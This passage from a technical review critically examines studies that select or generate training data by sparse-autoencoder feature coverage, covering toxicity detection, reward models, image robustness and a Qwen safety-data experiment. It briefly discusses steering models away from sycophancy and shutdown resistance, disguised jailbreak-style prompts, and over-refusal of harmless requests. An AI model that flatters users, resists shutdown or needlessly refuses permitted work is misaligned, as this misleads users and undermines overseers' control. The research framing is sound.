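| 6.9 billion | 550 billion | 22,000 | $65,000 | $98 million |

These figures leave out the cost of testing the models and training the SAEs, and small models often use processors less efficiently. The estimate for the largest model is at least plausible, because O'Brien and colleagues paid for all their pre-training runs under a contract worth $476,000.

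The smallest models may be too weak for this experiment. Rathi and Radford found that their models below 1.8 billion parameters did too poorly on medical exams to show whether filtering worked, so they measured how well these models predicted medical text instead. A small-scale version would need a similar measure, or simple synthetic tasks.

For larger models, researchers could test many features in each run. They could remove the examples for a random half of the 20 features in each run, then estimate each feature's effect by comparing the runs that kept its examples with the runs that did not. A few dozen runs might be enough, and 60 runs of the 1.8-billion-parameter model would cost about $50,000. This design assumes that the effects of different features are roughly additive, and testing every dose and type of removal would take more runs.

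Fine-tuning is much cheaper than pre-training. Fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters on 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each would take about ten minutes on one processor, so all 1,505 runs would cost about $750 before testing. These runs would directly test claims about post-training data, but they could not show what happens when a pattern is also missing from the pre-training data.

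## Generating data for missing features

Researchers have tested the repair claim mostly in post-training, where a few hundred new examples can change how a model behaves. In their FAC Synthesis method, Li and colleagues list the relevant features that a training set misses, have a language model write examples for each feature, and keep only the examples that activate that feature.

### How FAC Synthesis produces an example

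To find the missing features, the researchers compare the anchor set with a first batch of synthetic data. One such feature, 17612, is active on questions about cheating in school tests. The researchers give its description to a generator, normally Llama 3.1 8B, along with text excerpts that strongly activate it.

The generator writes several candidate requests, and the researchers measure how strongly each one activates the feature. Suppose three candidates activate it at strengths of 3.1, 1.4 and 0.2. The researchers show the generator the strongest as a good example and the weakest as a bad one, then ask for more candidates. If the new ones have strengths of 2.8, 1.9, 0.6 and 0, a threshold of 1 removes the last two, and the researchers keep the strongest of the rest. One real request produced this way was for an explanation of how people cheat on tests without getting into trouble, followed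 by a story about it.

The contrasting pair makes the generator more likely to activate the intended feature, as the comparison with the simpler prompting method showed. Li and colleagues also justify it with a bound on the sampling error:

expected sampling error ≤ √(2σ²H/n) + cH/n

Here n is the number of examples, H is the entropy of the synthetic dataset (how unpredictable it is), and σ² and c describe how much the loss varies. The researchers argue that the pair narrows what the generator writes and so reduces H. But if the examples are independent, H is n times the entropy of a single example, so n cancels out and adding examples doesn't change the bound. The bound is also lowest when all the examples are identical, even though such a dataset would have low coverage. The measured activations are a better reason to use the pair than this bound is.

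### Results on four tasks

For toxicity detection, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B as a classifier and tested it on ToxicChat, a set of 2,853 requests from real users. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, and random guessing would get about 7 because only 7.33 per cent of the requests are toxic. For judging helpful answers, they trained a reward model, which gives better answers higher scores, and measured how often it preferred the right answer in 2,985 pairs. Guessing would score 50. For instruction following, they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and had it respond to 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo then compared these answers with its own, and the score is the percentage of comparisons the fine-tuned model won.

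The fourth task is steering, which the researchers try on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and survival instinct (resisting shutdown). They average the difference in activations between two opposite answers across all the examples to get a direction, which they then add to or subtract from the model's activations. The score is the model's accuracy with the direction added minus its accuracy with the direction subtracted. If the model chose the intended answer 70 per cent of the time with the direction added and 30 per cent with it subtracted, the score would be 40.

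| Task | Missing features | Examples kept | Baseline | Full human dataset | Best rival method | FAC Synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity detection | 214 | 200 | 38.97 ± 2.74 | 49.59 ± 2.29 | 58.83 ± 3.80 | 62.60 ± 4.41 |
| Judging helpful answers | 312 | 300 | 62.90 ± 1.93 | 71.21 ± 2.18 | 72.75 ± 2.19 | 76.22 ± 1.03 |
| Steering sycophancy | 5 | 3 | 16.67 ± 38.44 | 28.00 ± 0.00 | 21.33 ± 19.63 | 40.67 ± 4.16 |
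| Steering survival instinct | 7 | 3 | −2.00 ± 6.93 | 14.00 ± 0.00 | 23.33 ± 10.26 | 40.00 ± 0.00 |
| Following instructions | 2,004 | 2,000 | 1.80 ± 0.46 | 5.18 ± 0.70 | 11.06 ± 1.11 | 21.26 ± 1.44 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations. Li and colleagues report a single training run for instruction following, so the deviations there measure something different from the rest. They match the error expected from testing on only 805 instructions.

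FAC Synthesis scored higher on every task than seven other methods of generating data, all using the same number of examples. On toxicity, it led SynAlign, a method that matches synthetic data to the distribution of real data, by 3.8 points, but both scores vary by about 4 points between runs. If each average comes from three runs, that lead is only about 1.1 times its standard error and could easily be due to chance. Under the same assumption, the lead in judging helpful answers is about 2.5 times its standard error.

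These toxicity results use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of extra weights. The researchers also tried freezing the language model and training only a final classification layer. Scores then varied much less, and FAC Synthesis led more clearly, with 49.12 ± 0.49 against 45.43 ± 0.88 for the best rival. SynAlign fell to 42.68, so the ranking of the other methods depends heavily on how the classifier is trained.

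The baseline is 38.97 ± 2.74 both with LoRA and with only the final layer trained. Two different procedures are unlikely to produce the same average and spread, so the researchers may have measured the baseline only once. If so, the 23.6-point gain on toxicity could include some benefit from LoRA itself. The gain with only the final layer trained is 10.2 points.

The steering results are the weakest. The steering direction is an average of differences from only three examples, and the baseline for sycophancy varied by 38 points between runs. The researchers also wrote the generator's instructions to match the test, in which a user states an opinion and the model chooses between answers A and B. They ran most of the other methods from published code, much of it designed for general instructions, so the format alone may have given FAC Synthesis an advantage.

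The relevance of the few steering features is also doubtful. One survival-instinct feature responds to insults such as "How incompetent are you?" GPT-4o mini judged it relevant because such remarks challenge the model's usefulness, but being insulted is quite different from being shut down.

### Coverage as a predictor

Li and colleagues next compared coverage with performance across synthetic datasets. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the two follow a straight line, and Spearman's compares only their rankings:

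| Task | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity detection | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Judging helpful answers | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Steering sycophancy | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Steering survival instinct | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Following instructions | 0.72 | 0.88 |

The paper does not state how many datasets are behind any of these figures. An appendix gives the Pearson correlation for toxicity as 0.93. If each of the eight methods supplied one dataset, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0.74 to 0.99 for the toxicity correlation and from 0.03 to 0.95 for the instruction-following correlation.

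Even a precise correlation would not show that coverage caused the better results, because the methods differ in much more than coverage. FAC Synthesis selects examples for coverage and also uses instructions written for each task. Its data could have the highest coverage and produce the best results even if coverage made no difference.

Other measures of diversity predicted toxicity scores much less well. Datasets with more varied words did worse (correlations of −0.58 and −0.33 for two versions of the measure), as did those with more varied grammar (−0.66). Measures of the spread of text embeddings, which are numerical summaries of meaning, had weak and inconsistent correlations. But coverage had an advantage because it counts only patterns that GPT-4o mini labelled relevant. A fairer comparison would list kinds of toxic request, such as theft, drug dealing and blackmail, and count how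 many each dataset contains. If this count predicted performance as well as coverage does, developers would not need an SAE.

### Controls on the toxicity task

The researchers also compared different ways of choosing what to write about, with the same number of examples:

| Target of the synthetic data | Toxicity score | Gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 38.97 | – |
| Clusters of raw activations | 45.57 | 6.60 |
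| Random SAE features | 50.61 | 11.64 |
| Missing relevant features | 62.60 | 23.63 |

For the cluster control, Li and colleagues grouped the model's raw activations by similarity, without an SAE, and generated examples for groups that the data rarely covered. They conclude from the control's lower score that SAE features are a better guide than clusters. This may be right, but the clusters were a weak comparison. Three established ways of generating data that use no internal features scored between 50.5 and 50.9, about the same as randomly chosen SAE features.

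The 12-point difference between random features and missing relevant ones is larger, and it is the best evidence that the choice of features matters. But the missing features were both absent from the initial data and relevant to toxicity, whereas a random feature might respond to dates or to the word "According". Asking for a toxic request based on dates is likely to produce a strained example, so relevance alone might explain the whole difference.

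A control set written for relevant features that the data already covers would separate the effect of filling gaps from the effect of adding relevant examples. Li and colleagues report only the overall ToxicChat score, but they could also check which requests improved. If filling gaps repairs specific weaknesses, scores should rise most on requests that activate the formerly missing features.

They did vary coverage while keeping their own method the same, by generating data for only some of the missing features:

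| Share of missing features targeted | Toxicity (final layer only) | Judging helpful answers | Steering sycophancy | Steering survival instinct | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 45.60 | 68.64 | 6.00 | 21.33 | 10.19 |
| 60% | 46.62 | 71.64 | 18.67 | 28.67 | 18.06 |
| 100% | 49.12 | 74.76 | 40.67 | 40.00 | 21.26 |

Performance improved on every task as the data targeted more features. On toxicity, the first 30 per cent of features produced about two-thirds of the total gain. Targeting more features still helped when the researchers fixed the number of toxicity examples at 200, so the improvement was not simply due to more data.

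This is better evidence for coverage than the correlations, since the generator and instructions stayed the same. It doesn't show that the features themselves matter, because 200 examples written for 214 features include many more kinds of toxic request than 200 written for 64. Targeting a varied list of subjects might have the same effect.

The researchers also repeated the process on a model they had already trained with synthetic data. They found 113 features still missing, and their new examples activated 72 of them (63.72 per cent). The toxicity score rose from 61.08 to 64.18. This fits the repair claim, but the model also received more training, and the researchers do not report a second round with the same amount of other data for comparison. The 3.1-point gain is also smaller than the run-to-run standard deviation of the original result.

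### A human dataset with full coverage

A classifier trained on the full human dataset scored only 49.59 on toxicity, 13 points below one trained with FAC Synthesis. The anchor set is a tenth of HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations that also supplies the human-written training data for this task. Li and colleagues do not define the full dataset, but if it is all of HH-RLHF, it contains the anchor set and would activate every feature the anchor set activates, so its coverage would be 100 per cent by definition. The classifier trained on it still did worse than one whose synthetic examples activated 82 per cent of the missing features.

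The human data could have done worse for several reasons:

- The researchers labelled every request from one part of HH-RLHF as toxic because people wrote that part to provoke harmful answers. Some of those requests may be harmless on their own, which would make the labels less accurate.
- Some features may be active on only a handful of the collection's roughly 86,000 examples. The synthetic data has about one example in 200 for each feature, so the classifier sees each pattern relatively more often.
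- The generator's instructions ask for casual requests of 5 to 60 words, with slang and mild grammar mistakes. This probably makes them resemble the real messages in ToxicChat more closely than the human-written training data does.

The coverage score reflects none of these differences. If the full dataset contains the anchor set, this comparison is a clear exception to the claim that higher coverage produces better models. The weaker claim that coverage helps among datasets of similar size, style and accuracy could still be true.

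### Features from other models

If the missing features show what a particular model has yet to learn, that model should benefit most from data targeting its own features. Li and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B. They tried all 27 combinations of which model supplied the features, which wrote the examples and which was trained on them.

Each model gained more from another model's features than from its own. Llama's features helped both Mistral and Qwen2 more than their own did, and Mistral's features helped Llama most. With Qwen2 as the toxicity classifier, switching from its own features to Llama's raised the score by 1.60 to 5.13 points, depending on which model wrote the examples. Yet before this training, Qwen2 was a much better classifier than Llama, scoring 51.44 against 38.97.

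The researchers see this as a sign that different models share similar features, so a weaker model can help train a stronger one. That would explain why features transfer between models, but not why another model's features work better. A simpler explanation is that the feature descriptions act as a list of topics. Some SAEs may produce a clearer or more varied list than others, and a good list would improve the data for any model. Qwen2 had the fewest features that GPT-4o mini rated as definitely toxic, which might make its list less useful.

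If this explanation is right, FAC Synthesis could still be a practical way to generate data, but researchers would learn little from a missing feature about the weaknesses of the model it came from. They could test the explanation by having a language model list 214 kinds of toxic request, without using an SAE, and generating data from that list.

### The effect of the examples themselves

The choice of generator matters even when the target features are the same. When only the final layer was trained, toxicity scores were 1.9 to 4.2 points higher with examples written by Llama than with examples written by GPT-4o mini, across all five randomness settings. The largest total gain in this setup was 10.2 points, and switching to GPT-4o mini at the same setting removed about 40 per cent of it. GPT-4o mini's examples may have activated fewer of the missing features, but they may also have been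 less useful in other ways.

Errors in the list of features made less difference. As described earlier, flipping a fifth of the relevance labels changed about a third of the combined target list and lowered the toxicity score by 2.9 points. When Li and colleagues instead kept the list but replaced a fifth of the feature descriptions with those of randomly chosen features, the score fell by 3.8 points, to 58.85. Both drops are smaller than the standard deviation of 4.4 points between runs, so the difference between them means little. The results suggest that accurate descriptions matter about as much as an accurate list.

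The researchers take this as evidence that their method tolerates mistakes, which is useful in practice. But if specific gaps were causing the classifier's errors, one might expect such a large change in the list to do more damage. The new targets may have covered similar subjects to the old ones, so the generator wrote similar requests.

For instruction following, the generator's instructions again go beyond covering features and require detailed, logically structured answers with headings and bullet points. A judge such as GPT-4 Turbo may rate answers in that format higher. FAC Synthesis also won 20.27 per cent of comparisons on the length-corrected version of the test, so longer answers probably don't explain its lead, but this correction doesn't adjust for formatting.

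### Small gains in reasoning

The gains almost disappear on tests that depend on several steps of reasoning. Li and colleagues tried GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench, a programming test:

| Model | GSM8K before | GSM8K after | LiveCodeBench before | LiveCodeBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.78% | 84.53% | 12.21% | 12.21% |
| Mistral 7B | 60.73% | 62.24% | 6.87% | 8.40% |
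| Qwen2 7B | 85.29% | 85.60% | 10.69% | 11.45% |

The LiveCodeBench percentages all correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 131. If the test had 131 problems, the models solved zero, two and one more after training. The researchers do not report a control for either test, so ordinary fine-tuning might have produced the same small gains.

They suggest that reasoning depends on mechanisms spread over several layers, which features from a single layer cannot capture. Another possible reason is that a text can activate a feature without teaching the related skill. For example, a problem about percentages activates a feature for percentages even if its solution is too unclear to learn from. Detecting toxicity is closer to recognising a pattern, so an example that contains the pattern may be enough.

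### Qwen's safety data

In May 2026, the Qwen Team applied a similar idea to safety training, in which a model learns to refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. They started from WildJailbreak, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts, some direct and some disguised. They used features from layer 30 of Qwen3 8B, and a language model rated how relevant each feature was to safety.

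For each target feature, a generator wrote a direct request and then rewrote it in disguised forms. It also wrote a refusal if the request was harmful, or a normal answer if it was harmless. The researchers kept only the prompts that activated the intended feature. These examples covered 99.74 per cent of the target features, far more than the same number of safety examples written without targeting particular features. Since the coverage score uses the same test that the researchers used to select the examples, this figure mainly confirms that the selection worked.

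They then fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on 50,000 general examples plus different safety data:

| Safety examples | Complied with harmful prompts | Refused harmless prompts | Safety accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 3.5% | 61.75% |
| 8,000 from WildJailbreak | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| 4,000 from WildJailbreak and 4,000 random synthetic | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% |
| 4,000 from WildJailbreak and 4,000 feature-driven | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |
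| 40,000 from WildJailbreak | 16.5% | 43.0% | 70.25% |
| 120,000 from WildJailbreak | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% |

The Qwen Team emphasise that feature-driven data raised safety accuracy from 72.00 to 77.75 per cent compared with random synthetic data. The figures in the table correspond to

accuracy = ½ × [(100 − harmful compliance) + (100 − harmless refusal)]

Refusals of harmless prompts fell by 15.5 points, while compliance with harmful ones rose by 4 points. The 5.75-point gain is half the difference between these two changes. The improvement therefore came entirely from fewer needless refusals, and the model became slightly less safe in the narrower sense that it refused fewer harmful requests.

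Feature-driven data made the model more compliant overall, but also better at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones. The model trained with random synthetic data refused harmful prompts 44 percentage points more often than harmless ones, and feature-driven data widened that gap to 55.5 points. Which model is preferable depends on how a developer weighs complying with harmful prompts against refusing harmless ones. If both kinds of prompt were equally common and the first error were four times as bad as the second, the two models would do about equally well. In ordinary use, where most prompts are harmless, needless refusals would count for more.

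All the rates in the table are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests that the test had about 200 prompts of each kind. With so few prompts, the 4-point rise in harmful compliance could easily be due to chance. The 15.5-point fall in refusals of harmless prompts is too large to explain by the choice of prompts alone, but differences between training runs could account for part of it. Using 40,000 WildJailbreak examples instead of 8,000 raised these refusals from 34.5 to 43.0 per cent, but using 120,000 lowered them to 21.5 per cent. The Qwen Team do not report how much results varied between runs in this experiment.

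The Qwen Team had hoped that targeting missing features would teach the model to refuse unusual harmful requests, but the results do not show this. Better harmless examples may have contributed more to the gain than wider coverage did. The feature-driven method produces both direct and disguised versions of a request, so it may have taught the model that an odd-looking prompt can be innocent. The team do not report a control that matches the two synthetic sets for the style and quality of their examples, and they accept that coverage alone doesn't guarantee better behaviour. Results were very similar when Gemini 3 Flash wrote both the prompts and the responses, so the gain does not seem to depend on a particular generator.

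### Replication

The Qwen experiment is the closest thing so far to an independent replication of FAC Synthesis. A different team, using a different model and SAE, also found that examples written for chosen features worked better overall than the same number of less targeted ones. But the team tested refusals instead of toxicity detection, and did not repeat any of Li and colleagues' experiments.

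No other group appears to have published a replication, although Li and colleagues presented the work in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. They have released their code and the SAEs for Llama, Mistral and Qwen2, so another team could repeat the toxicity experiment without training an SAE, which took the original researchers about four and a half hours on four processors. Each dataset has only 200 synthetic examples, so the team could also do enough training runs to settle whether FAC Synthesis outperforms SynAlign.

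## Selecting existing data by feature coverage

FAC Synthesis and the Qwen Team's method both depend on the quality of generated text. Selecting existing examples avoids this, but it can still change the length, difficulty and accuracy of the training data along with its feature coverage.

### Greedy selection

The usual method is greedy. A program picks the example that adds the most uncovered features, marks those features as covered, and repeats until it has used up the budget. Suppose the library can afford to train on only three of five questions, which between them activate six features:

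| Question | Active features | New at step 1 | New at step 2 | New at step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Opening hours, fines, renewals | 3 (chosen) | – | – |
| B | Opening hours, fines | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| C | Renewals, loans | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| D | Loans, braille books | 2 | 2 (chosen) | – |
| E | E-books | 1 | 1 | 1 (chosen) |

Questions A, D and E cover all six features, and no other set of three does. A random set of three covers 4.8 features on average, mostly because it tends to miss braille books or e-books, each of which appears in only one question.

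Greedy selection can miss the best set because an early choice may overlap with later ones, but it always covers at least 63 per cent (1 − 1/e) as many features as the best set of the same size. Once it has covered every feature, no further example adds coverage, so it needs a rule for continuing. It can clear its list of covered features and start again, or give a declining reward for each further activation of a covered feature.

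### Instruction tuning

Yang and colleagues use a looser rule, going through the data from the longest instruction to the shortest and keeping any example that adds at least one new feature. Their second method keeps an example if it activates less than 80 per cent of the features covered so far. Taken literally, this rule would exclude almost nothing once many features are covered, so it would come close to taking the longest instructions.

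They selected from two public collections, Alpaca (52,000 examples) and WizardLM (70,000), and fine-tuned Llama 2 13B. The table shows how often the model obeyed every instruction in a prompt on IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, such as using a keyword at least three times:

| Examples selected | Best method without an SAE | First SAE method | Second SAE method |
|---|---|---|---|
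| 1,000 from Alpaca | 21.6% | 26.8% | 23.5% |
| 3,000 from Alpaca | 30.3% | 29.8% | 28.8% |
| 5,000 from Alpaca | 27.4% | 27.0% | 29.0% |
| 1,000 from WizardLM | 25.5% | 24.8% | 25.8% |
| 3,000 from WizardLM | 30.9% | 34.8% | 29.8% |
| 5,000 from WizardLM | 32.7% | 32.0% | 33.5% |

An SAE method led in five of the six rows, but which one led varied, and one lead was only 0.3 points. Training on all the data gave 36.2 per cent for Alpaca and 35.5 per cent for WizardLM. The first method had a much larger lead on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a language model compares answers. With 5,000 WizardLM examples, it won 19.6 per cent of comparisons, against 3.4 to 5.9 per cent for three competing methods.

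Length could explain some of these gains. In Alpaca, the correlation between a text's length and its number of active features was 0.92, so selecting texts with more active features also favours longer texts. The methods compared included choosing the longest instructions, which did best on 3,000 Alpaca examples, but did not include random selection.

Cui and colleagues later made it possible to compare these methods with random selection. They used them to select 50,000 conversations from the pool of 939,000 and fine-tuned Qwen3 models on the result. Their own method, H-MSAE, learns broad and narrow features together and links each narrow feature to the broader ones that tend to be active on the same examples. An example about whippets can then also count towards dogs. H-MSAE gives more weight to examples that a separate model rates highly, and it sets quotas for texts of different lengths.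 The scores below, for Qwen3 4B, combine six objective tests with three in which a language model judges the answers:

| Selection method | Score |
|---|---|
| Random (one run) | 55.54 |
| Yang and colleagues' first method | 55.74 ± 0.39 |
| Yang and colleagues' second method | 56.45 |
| Random with length quotas | 56.64 ± 0.66 |
| Quality ratings with length quotas | 58.14 ± 0.43 |
| H-MSAE | 58.86 ± 0.13 |

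Yang and colleagues' methods did about as well as random selection. H-MSAE beat random selection with the same quotas by 2.22 points, but quality ratings alone account for 1.50 points, leaving 0.72 for coverage. Selecting for coverage of only the narrowest features scored 57.54, less than selecting by quality ratings alone. This is a reason to be wary of relying on very narrow features, which splitting also affects most.

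The gains also depend on the type of test. With Llama 3.1 8B, random selection had the highest objective score, at 64.56 against 63.03 for H-MSAE. H-MSAE scored higher overall because the judge preferred its answers.

### Influence and prominence

Jing and colleagues select mathematics problems by their likely effect on training rather than by which features they activate. A small model attempts each of 103,022 problems, and they calculate how learning from its attempts would push the activations along each feature's direction. They consider the problems with the strongest effects first, and keep a problem only if its pattern of effects differs enough from those already kept. They also keep the problems that the small model never solves, which produce no such signal. In total, they keep about 43 per cent of the data.

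After 900 training steps, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 52.4 per cent on six tests when trained on the selected problems and 49.5 per cent when trained on all of them. The same procedure without an SAE reached 50.8 per cent, which is evidence that sparse features help. But the comparison did not include a random subset of equal size. At 128 problems a step, the model went through the selected problems about 2.6 times and the full set 1.1 times, so repetition may explain part of the gain.

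*IRDS* (2026) relates more directly to the claim about failure, because it gives extra weight to features associated with the model's remaining wrong answers. In Jing and colleagues' comparison, it averaged 50.1 per cent, only 0.6 points above training on all the data.

*Follow the Features* takes nearly the opposite approach, choosing 100 examples in which a dataset's most prominent features are strong. On one of two datasets, its selection scored lower than random selection on standard benchmarks (23.70 against 24.13) but higher on judged answers. Two of its top four features have labels about numbers and quotation marks, and a third is labelled the possessive "'s", so it is hard to see what skills examples chosen for them would teach.

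### Accuracy on the worst group

Average scores can hide what happens on rare cases. If rare cases make up 2 per cent of a test and the model's failure rate on them falls from 40 to 20 per cent, its average accuracy rises by only 0.4 points. Worst-group accuracy is a better measure. Researchers divide the test into groups and report the lowest accuracy of any group.

*Mind the Tail* (Zhang, Hulkund and colleagues, 2026) applied this measure to image classifiers. Its main test was Waterbirds, a dataset in which most training images show waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. A classifier can do well on average by relying on the background, but it then fails on waterbirds shown on land. With a tenth of the training data, a rival method, D² Pruning, had a higher average accuracy than random selection (89.0 against 84.1 per cent) but a lower worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on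 the worst of the four combinations of bird type and background (47.0 against 52.3 per cent).

The researchers use an SAE with 16,384 features, trained on the activations of DINOv3, a general image model. They greedily choose images to increase

F(S) = Σ log(1 + the total strength of feature c over the selected images S)

where the sum runs over all features c. The first unit of strength on a feature adds 0.69 to the score and the tenth adds only 0.10, so the method turns to features with little support. A second term, local support, credits an image with a small part of the features of images that have it among their three nearest neighbours. Isolated oddities therefore earn less than rare images that resemble others.

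The table gives worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds and for Spawrious, another dataset with misleading backgrounds:

| Dataset | Share of data kept | Random | Best of nine other methods | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 10% | 52.3% | 61.0% | 68.6% |
| Waterbirds | 30% | 67.5% | 70.4% | 77.9% |
| Waterbirds | 50% | 68.8% | 79.4% | 79.3% |
| Spawrious | 10% | 63.8% | 74.6% | 74.3% |
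| Spawrious | 30% | 72.6% | 76.7% | 74.7% |
| Spawrious | 50% | 68.8% | 75.3% | 72.3% |

The method beat random selection every time and had a clear lead on small Waterbirds subsets, but it never came first on Spawrious. It also did not beat training on all the data, which gave 80.1 per cent on Waterbirds and 76.3 per cent on Spawrious.

The size of the lead is uncertain because the researchers appear to have tuned the method on the same test scores. With a tenth of Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy ranged from 62.8 to 71.5 per cent depending on the number of neighbours. Training the SAE on Waterbirds images instead of a general collection lowered accuracy to 63.4 per cent. All these versions still did better than the best rival.

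### Coverage, local support and sparse features

Zhang and colleagues also tested each part of the method separately, and replaced the sparse features with DINOv3's original, dense ones. The results below are for a tenth of the data, and NABirds is a test of recognising bird species:

| Features used for coverage | Features used for local support | NABirds accuracy | Waterbirds worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
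| Sparse | Sparse | 42.9% | 68.6% |
| Sparse | Not used | 37.9% | 65.7% |
| Dense | Dense | 34.9% | 68.0% |
| Dense | Not used | 31.8% | 65.7% |
| Not used | Sparse | 37.5% | 48.3% |
| Not used | Dense | 38.1% | 38.0% |
| Random selection | – | 35.6% | 52.3% |

On Waterbirds, coverage produced most of the improvement, and local support without it did worse than random selection. Sparse features made almost no difference to robustness here, since coverage alone scored 65.7 per cent with or without them. They mattered more for recognising species. They also improved the complete method on larger Waterbirds subsets, by 3.5 points with 30 per cent of the data and 3.9 points with half.

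This is better evidence on the value of sparse features than Li and colleagues' proof that an SAE measures feature coverage exactly while clusters of dense activations only approximate it. The proof defines coverage in terms of SAE features, so it cannot show that these features are more useful for training than dense activations.

Much of the gain in robustness came from a better mix of groups. Images whose background did not match the bird made up 4.0 per cent of the random subset and 18.8 per cent of the coverage subset. When Zhang and colleagues drew images at random but copied the coverage subset's group sizes, worst-group accuracy rose from 52.3 to 63.7 per cent. The mix of groups accounts for 11.4 of the 16.3 points gained by the coverage subset. Anyone with background labels could have achieved that part of the gain without using features, but the coverage method found the mismatched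 images without them.

### Rare features and recognition

Selecting data for rare features can conflict with selecting it for coverage. When Zhang and colleagues ranked NABirds images only by how rare their features were, the resulting classifier scored 33.1 per cent, lower than a classifier trained on randomly selected images. The subset gave rare features 8.2 times their usual support, but many of its images were atypical. In Suresh and colleagues' experiment, the highest-energy stories were likewise not the most useful for training.

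A higher coverage count did not generally go with a better classifier either. The researchers report how many features each method covered with a tenth of NABirds:

| Method | Features covered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RAM-APL | 7,449 | 39.3% |
| CCS | 7,855 | 39.7% |
| Random | 7,973 | 35.6% |
| EL2N | 8,181 | 16.8% |
| K-Center | 8,215 | 31.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 8,951 | 42.9% |

The rank correlation between coverage and accuracy is −0.81 across random selection and the nine rival methods. It is still −0.35 with Zhang and colleagues' method included, even though that method had the highest coverage and accuracy. EL2N tends to select images that are hard for a classifier, which may activate more unusual features but be poor examples for a small training set. This is a clear case against using raw coverage to compare datasets selected in different ways.

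The results for individual features are more favourable. One feature responds to human hands and is active on only 160 of 23,929 training images. Random selection kept 20 of these images, from 20 species, and the coverage method kept 60, from 50 species. Accuracy on test images that strongly activate the feature was 28.6 per cent with random selection and 51.4 per cent with the coverage method. The test sample may be small, since these percentages would fit 10 and 18 correct answers out of 35. The researchers also chose this feature as an illustration.

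They also compared all the features whose support had risen, fallen or stayed about the same relative to random selection. Accuracy improved on images with any of the three kinds of feature, but most where support had risen. Among the selection studies, this comparison comes closest to directly testing whether adding examples of rare features reduces failures on them. It is not conclusive, because accuracy on images with rare features may have started lower and so had more room to improve.

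The benefit was smaller on broad data. With a tenth of ImageNet, the method scored 49.2 per cent, compared with 48.6 per cent for random selection and 50.1 per cent for CCS, which samples across levels of difficulty.

### Common features first, rare features later

A model may need different examples at different stages of training. Zhou, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection*, choose a new subset for every pass through the data, using the score

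score = α × common + (1 − α) × rare − λ log(1 + u)

Here "common" is higher for examples with frequent features, "rare" is higher for those with infrequent ones, and u is the number of times the model has already trained on the example. The weight α falls over time, so training moves from common features to rare ones. The last term, weighted by λ, lowers the score of examples used often so that training rotates through the examples.

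On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the full method matched the 79.1 per cent accuracy of training on everything. Zhou and colleagues then removed parts of the score:

| Parts of the score | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Common features, rare features and rotation | 79.1% |
| The same, with a fixed balance between common and rare | 78.2% |
| Rotation alone | 78.1% |
| Rare features and rotation | 78.1% |
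| Common features and rotation | 77.2% |
| Common and rare features without rotation | 76.4% |

Rotation alone, which uses no features, came within one point of the full method's average accuracy. Adding only rare features did not improve accuracy, and adding only common ones reduced it. The change from common to rare features may have helped, but average accuracy doesn't show whether the classifier made fewer mistakes on images with rare features.

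### Random selection at scale

Selection methods that seem to work well on small collections often lose their advantage on large ones. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) compared methods for choosing 10,000 instruction-tuning examples against five random draws. No method consistently beat random selection by more than one percentage point, and none of the differences was statistically significant, though a small advantage is hard to detect with only five draws.

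In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025), random selection did better than all but two of the methods tested. The best method, RDS+, compares examples using a language model's internal representations, without an SAE. It beat a balanced random sample at every size, and with about 6 per cent of the data it nearly matched training on the full dataset (50.8 against 50.9). But when the compute used for selection was included, RDS+ was worthwhile only for sets of roughly 326,000 examples or more.

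*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compared 15,607 reasoning examples, selected for their clear structure, with a random control set of the same size. The researchers predicted that training on the selected examples would score more than 2 points higher. The selected set gave 69.5 and the random set 69.0, while training on all 62,562 examples also gave 69.5.

Unlike these three studies, Cui and colleagues tested selection by SAE features. H-MSAE outperformed random selection at every size from 10,000 to 100,000 examples, but it also used quality ratings.

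Random selection may be hard to beat on average score because a large random sample already contains most of the patterns that affect it. A feature that occurs once in 100,000 examples has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing among 10,000 random ones, whereas greedy selection could ensure that it appears. But if the feature is equally rare in the test set, the average score will hardly change even if the model stops failing on it.

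## Concepts that the model or the dictionary never learned

Selecting or generating data by feature coverage can only fill gaps that involve a feature in the dictionary. Some concepts have no feature, either because the SAE did not learn one or because the language model does not represent the concept.

### Gaps in the data, the dictionary and the model

In the library example, the training set had no questions about braille books. Coverage was 80 per cent because the dictionary had a braille feature that the training data never activated. Now suppose the dictionary has no such feature. Braille questions in the anchor set then activate only features that the training data already covers, such as the one for loans, and coverage rises to 100 per cent:

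| Where braille is absent | Model represents it | Dictionary has a feature for it | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | Yes | Yes | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| Data and dictionary | Yes | No | 4 of 4 (100%) |
| Data, dictionary and model | No | No | 4 of 4 (100%) |

The training questions are the same in every row. A model that learned about braille in pre-training might answer braille questions well, while one that does not represent braille would probably fail. Both can still have a perfect coverage score. A better dictionary would reveal the gap in coverage only if the model represents braille.

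### Frequency and missing features

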